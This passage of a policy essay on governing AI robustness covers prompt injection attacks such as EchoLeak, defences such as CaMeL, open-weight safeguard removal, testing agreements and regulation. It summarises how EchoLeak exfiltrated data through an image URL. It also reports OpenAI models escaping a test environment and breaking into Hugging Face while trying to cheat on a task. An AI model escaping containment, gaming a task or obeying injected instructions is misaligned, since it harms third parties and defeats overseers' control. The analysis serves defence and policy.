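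Two months later, Aim Security revealed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that had a filter of the same kind. The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions that were worded as if for the employee and didn't mention AI, and the filter let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot found the email among the company's files and followed the instructions. It put confidential information into the web address of an image, and the employee's browser sent the information to the attacker when trying to load the image.

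Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE number, like any other software flaw, and said no customers had been affected. This much fits the innovation-first view well, because a private firm found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. But the fix closed one route of attack and did not make Copilot able to tell instructions from information.

In 2025 Microsoft also added Spotlighting to Prompt Shields. Nasr and colleagues built their own version of Spotlighting, and their attacks beat it more than 95 per cent of the time, though the rate for Microsoft's product may differ. Microsoft has kept updating the filter, so the tests of early 2025 may not describe the version on sale now, but they show that Prompt Shields had not solved the problem when Rosenbaum and Garcia Quint cited it. Microsoft doesn't claim that it had, and its security staff wrote in July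 2025 that they try to design products so that a successful injection does no harm.

### Assume the model will misbehave

The best argument for the analogy is that computer security has never depended on perfect programs. Similarly, Rescorla, who edited the current version of the protocol that replaced SSL, says the best current practice is to assume that an AI model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. For example, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that ordinary code check each action against what the user is allowed to do, and that a person approve payments and exports of data.

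Several imperfect layers can also stop more attacks than one. If two layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks independently, only 1 per cent get past both. If both miss the same attacks, 10 per cent still get through. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking filters did not stop their attacks, which suggests that similar filters share blind spots. Anthropic's coding agent therefore uses two different kinds of layer, one that inspects what comes into the model and one that blocks dangerous actions.

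Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich researchers went further in 2025 with CaMeL, which tries to restore the missing line between instructions and data. For a request to summarise the day's email, it works roughly like this:

1. A model that sees only the user's request writes a short program: fetch today's messages, summarise them, show the result.
2. A separate model reads the messages. It has no power to send or delete anything.
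3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and refuses any action that breaks a rule, such as sending a bank statement to an address that came from a stranger's email.

A hidden instruction to forward the bank statement then has no effect, because the model that reads it cannot act. With this guarantee, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 per cent for an agent with no protection. Schulhoff argued in his essay that CaMeL was easy to defeat when an agent may both read and send email, but in February 2026 he added a note saying that he had described CaMeL wrongly and that his attack would not work.

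The idea behind CaMeL is close to the compulsory controls in the Orange Book, which few customers wanted in the 1980s because they mostly trusted their own programs. People who let an AI agent read strangers' messages have much more reason to want that protection. They may still dislike the burden, as the earlier customers did, because somebody has to write the rules and the agent completes fewer tasks. CaMeL also can't stop a hidden instruction from making the agent's summary false.

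It doesn't stop jailbreaks either, because the harmful instruction comes from the user, through the trusted channel. The developer has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and the same question about a virus may come from a nurse or a terrorist. Access rules can't make that distinction, so developers still depend on training, filters and monitoring for suspicious users.

### Copies that nobody can recall

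All these repairs depend on the developer still controlling the model. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. The UK AI Security Institute found that people can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and switch off any separate filters. Davies estimated that open models are about 15 times easier to attack than closed ones.

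Old software, like a downloaded model, can stay in use after a safer version is released. WannaCry spread through computers whose owners had not installed a patch. Those owners were the victims and would have been better off with the patch, whereas someone who downloads a model to get help with an attack does not want a safer version. The comparison with software works better for prompt injection, because the person running the model is the one at risk and has a reason to update it.

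Developers might leave dangerous material out of the training data so that attackers have less to extract. The institute reports early evidence that this can work, but it is unclear how precisely developers can control what a model doesn't learn. In late 2025 the institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, strong safeguards on a closed model delay the misuse of a new ability by months, which gives hospitals, software makers and others some time to prepare.

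## What governments now do about AI robustness

Governments fund research on AI robustness, coordinate, buy, prosecute and make rules, as they did for computer security, but the companies that build the models do most of the robustness work. For much of 2026, American officials focused more on how much damage a hacker could do with a new model than on how easily somebody could turn a model against its own users.

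### Who pays for the research

The military began paying for computer security research before most companies took an interest, but with AI the order was nearly reversed. In 2013 researchers, several of them at Google, reported that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make a program mislabel it. DARPA started its main programme on the problem, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, about six years later. Its teams built free tools for attacking and testing models, but worked mostly on programs that recognise images and sounds. DARPA's newer SABER programme pays people to attack the AI that the military plans to use in battle, much as the Air Force once paid people to break into Multics.

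Civilian grants have been small. The National Science Foundation offered $20 million in 2023 for research on safe machine learning, part of it from the charity Open Philanthropy. Britain's AI Security Institute offered £8.5 million in 2024 for work on AI's wider risks. In 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems do what their developers intend, with Amazon and Anthropic among the backers.

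AI companies don't publish what they spend on robustness, so their spending can't be compared exactly with the government's, but the difference in scale is clear. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system. The company held back a general release and gave some companies that run critical infrastructure early access so they could repair their systems first. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* values Anthropic's commitment at $100 million, ten times CAISI's annual budget, though most of that was credit for using the model and so cost Anthropic less.

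Publicly funded work has still produced useful knowledge. In early experiments on agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, NIST staff concluded that tests have to adapt to each new system and should count repeated attempts, because an attacker can try more than once. Months later, Nasr and colleagues showed how badly published defences held up against adaptive attacks. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute later worked with Gray Swan and several AI companies to analyse a public contest in which, NIST reports, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. According to the institute's site, an earlier contest drew 1.8 million attacks, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. The test that Anthropic and OpenAI used to report their progress in September 2026 came out of contests like these.

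### Testing by agreement

CAISI tests AI models under voluntary agreements with the companies that develop them. The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the work would include evaluating models before release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to Resilient Cyber (2026), a newsletter for security professionals.

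Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) adds that developers may hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these models is a sensible way to find out what a model could do for a terrorist who had got past its safeguards, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to get past them. That requires attacking the finished product, as the British institute does when it looks for jailbreaks.

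The same is true of the testing scheme in President Trump's executive order of June 2026. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text. The scheme works roughly like this:

1. Agencies led by the Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
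2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is above the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

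Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order rules out using this scheme to create a licence or permit for releasing a model.

The Orange Book was slow and hard to interpret, but any company could read it, whereas the threshold for a covered model is secret. Officials completed the voluntary framework in early August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had still not published it. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked the President to release it. There is good reason to keep some of the tests secret, since a detailed hacking test could teach people to hack, but much less reason to hide the rules about who gets access and how long a review takes.

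Mingyan Liu also objects to the NSA's double role. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), she points out that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models are above it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. She suggests bringing in government-funded research centres that take no money from AI developers, and names four, including the Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, but they would need people who understand the newest models, and every AI company needs those people too.

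CAISI's director lost the job within days of getting it in April, and the next one, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in. The centre, now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, stopped publishing its reports on particular models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan for three senior officials to work under the President's science adviser and the national cyber director. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the President could bring the centre more money and attention. Others feared that officials would soften its findings to please the industry. NIST's reputation in cryptography suffered when people learned how much influence the NSA had had, and outsiders can't check whether something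 similar is happening at the centre now that it has stopped publishing those reports.

### When the agents got out

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts more than a million AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its computers. The company had reported the attack to the police and suspected that a leading AI laboratory was behind it. On 21 July OpenAI admitted that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had carried out the attack. The models had escaped an internal test environment and were trying to cheat on the task OpenAI had given them. Klonick (2026) stresses in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the test.

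This was a failure of containment, the measures that keep a system under test away from the outside world. It was not a robustness failure in the strict sense, because nobody had manipulated these models. By late August Anthropic, Meta and the British institute had all announced serious containment failures of their own, according to LawAI (2026), the research group that Winter directs. In September the news site Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had also accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

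In 1988 DARPA set up CERT within about six weeks of the worm. Washington responded faster this time. The day after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and keep the ability to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. It would apply to companies with $500 million in AI revenue, for models that used at least $100 million of computing in training. In early August the administration finished the testing framework, which the June order had already required by then. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, notes that this came weeks after the break-ins, but the framework covers how well models can hack, not how well companies contain them. At the end of September the White House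 announced an accord with six companies. None of these steps created a standing team to receive reports of AI incidents.

Some coordination already exists. The Software Engineering Institute has run a response team for AI security incidents since 2023, alongside CERT. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, share information about weaknesses and threats under an agreement. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre where companies could exchange warnings about AI. The June order's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, handles flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, so it isn't meant for reports of attacks on AI systems, such as a new way to hijack an email assistant.

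For five days in July, one company knew it had been attacked but not by whom, while the company responsible had not yet told the public. If both had been required to notify the same centre, it might have connected their reports sooner. At LawAI's event with CSIS in August, Mackenzie Arnold said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting, with power to investigate serious incidents.

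Companies also need a reason to report dangers they find. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, worry that a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its next model may keep quiet if the last company to alarm officials had its product banned. The 2015 information-sharing law addressed a similar fear by protecting companies from lawsuits over what they shared. But it was written to cover signs of attacks on computers, and it would not stop the government from acting against a model.

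Klonick thinks the Kill Switch Act solves the wrong problem. A kill switch fits OpenAI's account of models so capable that they broke out, which she says also serves as advertising. She thinks the company had switched off its own safeguards and set up its test environment badly. She therefore wants Congress to require incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain models, security standards for internal tests, and liability for harm to outsiders. Ordinary software companies avoided these kinds of rules for decades. Her diagnosis could be right even if the models were as capable as OpenAI said, because a very capable model needs better containment.

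### What agencies ask for when they buy

Three memos from the White House budget office set the main rules for civilian agencies that buy and use AI. Two memos from April 2025 require agencies to test AI before using it for decisions with serious effects on people, and to address data rights and dependence on one supplier. A third, from December 2025, concerns political bias in language models. None of them specifies how well a system must resist prompt injection or jailbreaks.

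Congress went further for the military in the defence act for fiscal 2026. It told the Pentagon to write a security policy for its AI systems that covers threats such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, and to draw up security standards for the companies that supply them. This could lead to the first procurement standard for AI robustness. But listing threats falls far short of defining a test that a product can fail, and the supplier forms of 2024 show how easily a security requirement can be reduced to signing a form.

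The Pentagon has used its buying power over AI most forcefully in a dispute about how it could use the models, not how well they withstood attack. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

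There is probably more demand for a robustness standard than there was for the stronger Orange Book classes, which required compulsory access controls that most customers in the 1980s saw little use for. Buyers now want AI agents but are holding back because they can't tell which ones are safe. The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* quotes CAISI as saying that worries about the security of AI agents "hinder adoption today" in federal agencies.

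*Microsoft encourages governments to adopt cyber procurement requirements for AI tools* (Beard, 2025) reports that Microsoft has urged governments to include security requirements when they buy AI. Microsoft is well placed to meet such requirements, as it was with the supplier forms, which were based on a NIST framework that drew partly on Microsoft's own development method. Its support shows that large vendors can accept purchasing rules, but gives little indication of whether the rules would be strict enough.

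*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of seven American schemes for enforcing security in industries such as nuclear power and health care, compares four ways to govern the security of AI developers. Binding federal standards would reach every developer of high-risk models but would burden industry most. A scheme that let developers sell to the government only if they adopted certain practices would burden industry less, but it would reach only those that wanted federal business, and very strict terms might drive them away. An industry certificate would be weaker still, and self-regulation weakest. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they concern protecting developers from theft and misuse more than the robustness of the models. The history of SCOMP and the A1 class supports their concern that very strict terms might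 drive developers away.

A modest purchasing rule could avoid the problem. An agency could require the known defences that FAR.AI found missing from some models, and require AI agents to get a person's approval before sending money or deleting files. This would be more like the Air Force's locked-down version of Windows than an A1 computer, because buyers could easily check for these protections and ordinary customers would want them too.

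Cloud computing shows some sign of this approach. The FedRAMP programme approves cloud services for federal agencies. After the Hugging Face break-in, its director, Pete Waterman, told vendors that were slow to install patches to stay out of government. That requirement concerns ordinary software, but a similar one could cover AI products sold through the cloud.

### Punishing attackers and protecting testers

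In the June order, President Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. He named three existing laws, on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. The order created no new crime, and hacking with an AI agent was already the offence Morris was convicted of.

Other countries have punished people for misusing AI. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave a suspended three-year sentence to Ryuki Hayashi, who had no training in computing and had used chatbots to help write malicious software while hiding its purpose from them. Companies can also sue, as Microsoft did in December 2024 against a group that had used stolen customer credentials to reach its AI image service, bypassed the safeguards and sold access to others. Microsoft relied partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the court let it seize a website the group used.

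The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act probably fits prompt injection better than jailbreaks. The Second Circuit held that Morris had no authority to use a mail program to get into other people's computers. Someone who emails a stranger's AI assistant to make it forward bank statements is doing something similar. A jailbreaker usually has a valid account and breaks only the company's terms of use. Since the Supreme Court's Van Buren decision, that alone is unlikely to be a federal computer crime, so a prosecutor would need to charge whatever the person did with the model's answer.

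The same point helps honest testers, although they still face other risks. In 2022 the Justice Department promised not to charge good-faith security researchers, but it is unclear whether getting a chatbot to say something harmful counts as finding a security flaw. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting people who test AI models for bias and harmful output from the law against bypassing digital locks. Companies can also close testers' accounts. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith, and hundreds of researchers signed a letter in support.

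Criminal law is of little use against containment failures. Morris was guilty because he broke in on purpose, but OpenAI apparently didn't intend for its models to get into Hugging Face's computers. A company can be careless without committing Morris's crime, so the victims depend on civil lawsuits. Klonick lists the lack of clear liability among the problems the incident exposed.

### Binding rules

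In June 2026, less than two weeks after the executive order that ruled out licences, the US administration issued a binding order that banned access to Anthropic's Mythos worldwide. It acted because of a vulnerability that Anthropic said was common among publicly available models. Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that the administration also barred OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public, while Klonick describes OpenAI's delay as a response to a government request. Officials lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of the month.

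The government used export controls, as it had in the 1990s to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands. This time it wanted to keep a weakness from giving strangers a hacking tool, which was a better aim, but the method was just as blunt. Anthropic had no published standard to meet, so it could not have known in advance what would satisfy the officials. An appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD for similar vagueness.

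The table lists the other main rules and promises that bear on robustness.

| Measure | Applies from | Who it covers | What it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | Their developers | Test the models with attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | In the original law, August 2026 for systems such as hiring tools and August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices | Makers of high-risk systems | Resist data poisoning and manipulated inputs |
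| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Publish a safety plan and follow it; report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Publish a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours |
| White House accord | December 2026 and January 2027 | Six companies, voluntarily | Hire an auditor; set internal standards |

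Only Article 15 of the EU AI Act directly requires a finished AI system to be robust. Makers of high-risk systems have to take suitable measures against attackers who poison the training data or craft inputs that cause mistakes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this duty to December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. The article sets no limit on how many attacks may succeed. Technical standards will have to set one, but a test based on old attacks is weak evidence of how a system will handle new ones. Article 15 doesn't cover most of the office assistants and coding agents that people attack with prompt injection, because they aren't high-risk systems under the Act.

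The duties for general-purpose models do apply to the companies that make those assistants. Just Security objects that neither the Act nor its guidance specifies how far a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction, so companies decide for themselves what is safe enough. These binding duties to test and report still go further than anything American software makers faced after the Morris worm, and the EU can now fine companies that ignore them.

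The state laws rely on disclosure, and neither California nor New York can stop a release or demand a particular safeguard. California adopted much of what Bommasani and colleagues had recommended, including incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Most rules leave out dangers inside the laboratory, but California's law covers some of them by requiring developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. However, the law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone died or was injured, so the Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified.

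The state laws may not last in their present form. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June that members of both parties in Congress had circulated a draft to set up federal rules for AI and temporarily override some state laws. Earlier federal bills on advanced models had repeatedly stalled in committee, according to Just Security's commentary. If Congress overrides the states without passing many rules of its own, AI companies will be about as free of American mandates as software companies were in the 1990s.

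Opponents of regulation cite Europe as a warning. Resilient Cyber notes that the EU's economy was about as large as America's in 2014, and that America's is now about 41 per cent larger. It doesn't blame regulation for the whole gap. The AI Act became law only in August 2024, so it can't have caused a gap that had been opening for ten years, and comparisons in dollars also depend on exchange rates. The newsletter's figure of more than €50,000 in costs for each high-risk system is more relevant. That amount could matter a great deal to a start-up but hardly at all to Google. Even so, the newsletter says voluntary measures are unlikely to make software secure.

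### Six companies' promises

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on what the administration calls super intelligence. The companies made promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

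The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the new deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team that monitors the safety of its models, an outside auditor, and a published timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to check compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

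An outside auditor is an improvement on the supplier forms, which no outsider checked. But each company writes its own standards and hires its own auditor, and the published commitments include no common measure of robustness. One auditor could approve a company that tests its models only against old attacks, while another could require tests against adaptive attacks. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the commitments. Customers will be able to compare products if the auditors publish comparable results, but if the auditors report only to boards, outsiders will learn little more than they did from the forms.

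### A few firms instead of 60,000 computers

In 1988 American federal agencies ran networks on the internet and had funded the Berkeley team that wrote the fixes. Leading experts worked for the NSA or on its contracts, and anyone competent could study Berkeley's source code. Today a few companies own the leading models, pay for the computing and employ most of the people who know how the models work. Government testers need a developer's permission to examine its model.

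The small number of leading AI developers should make enforcement easier. After the Morris worm, a rule on patching would have had to reach about 60,000 computers on more than 500 networks. CAISI's five agreements and the accord's six signatures cover nearly all the leading American developers. With so few companies involved, the government can act quickly, as it did with the June ban. Just Security suggests that governments could also regulate AI through advanced chips, which only a handful of firms make. Governments could license the largest training runs or attach conditions to the use of the chips. That would let them decide who trains a powerful model, but they would still have to work out whether the finished model was robust.

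The same concentration makes a good rule harder to write. Officials in the 1970s could buy a computer, hire people to break into it and publish what they learned. CAISI can attack a model on sale, but it needs the developer's help to study training data, internal safeguards or an unreleased model. Leicht and Phillips-Robins call CAISI the government's deepest store of AI expertise, but judge that neither the government nor outside testers could evaluate models at scale before release. They expect that without civilian experts, decisions in a crisis will fall to the military and intelligence agencies, which tend towards secrecy. The secret threshold in the June order is already a step in that direction.

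The government's loss of buying power is easier to exaggerate. It was already too small a customer in the 1980s to change how companies built operating systems, yet twenty years later the Air Force still got Microsoft to supply the settings it wanted. Today, even the full $200 million of a Pentagon contract would be under 2 per cent of the roughly $13 billion that OpenAI took in during 2025.

A rule for six companies would also do nothing about misuse of models that anyone can download and run at home. Resilient Cyber cites tests by the security firm AISLE in which all eight models tested, some of them small and free to download, found a flaw that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. AISLE had shown the models the relevant code, which makes the task much easier than searching a whole operating system.

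The lack of knowledge is the disadvantage a government can most easily fix with money. The British institute, whose findings helped OpenAI strengthen GPT-5.6, has a budget of about $80 million a year, judging by the Associated Press's comparison. The United States could afford a centre of that size many times over.
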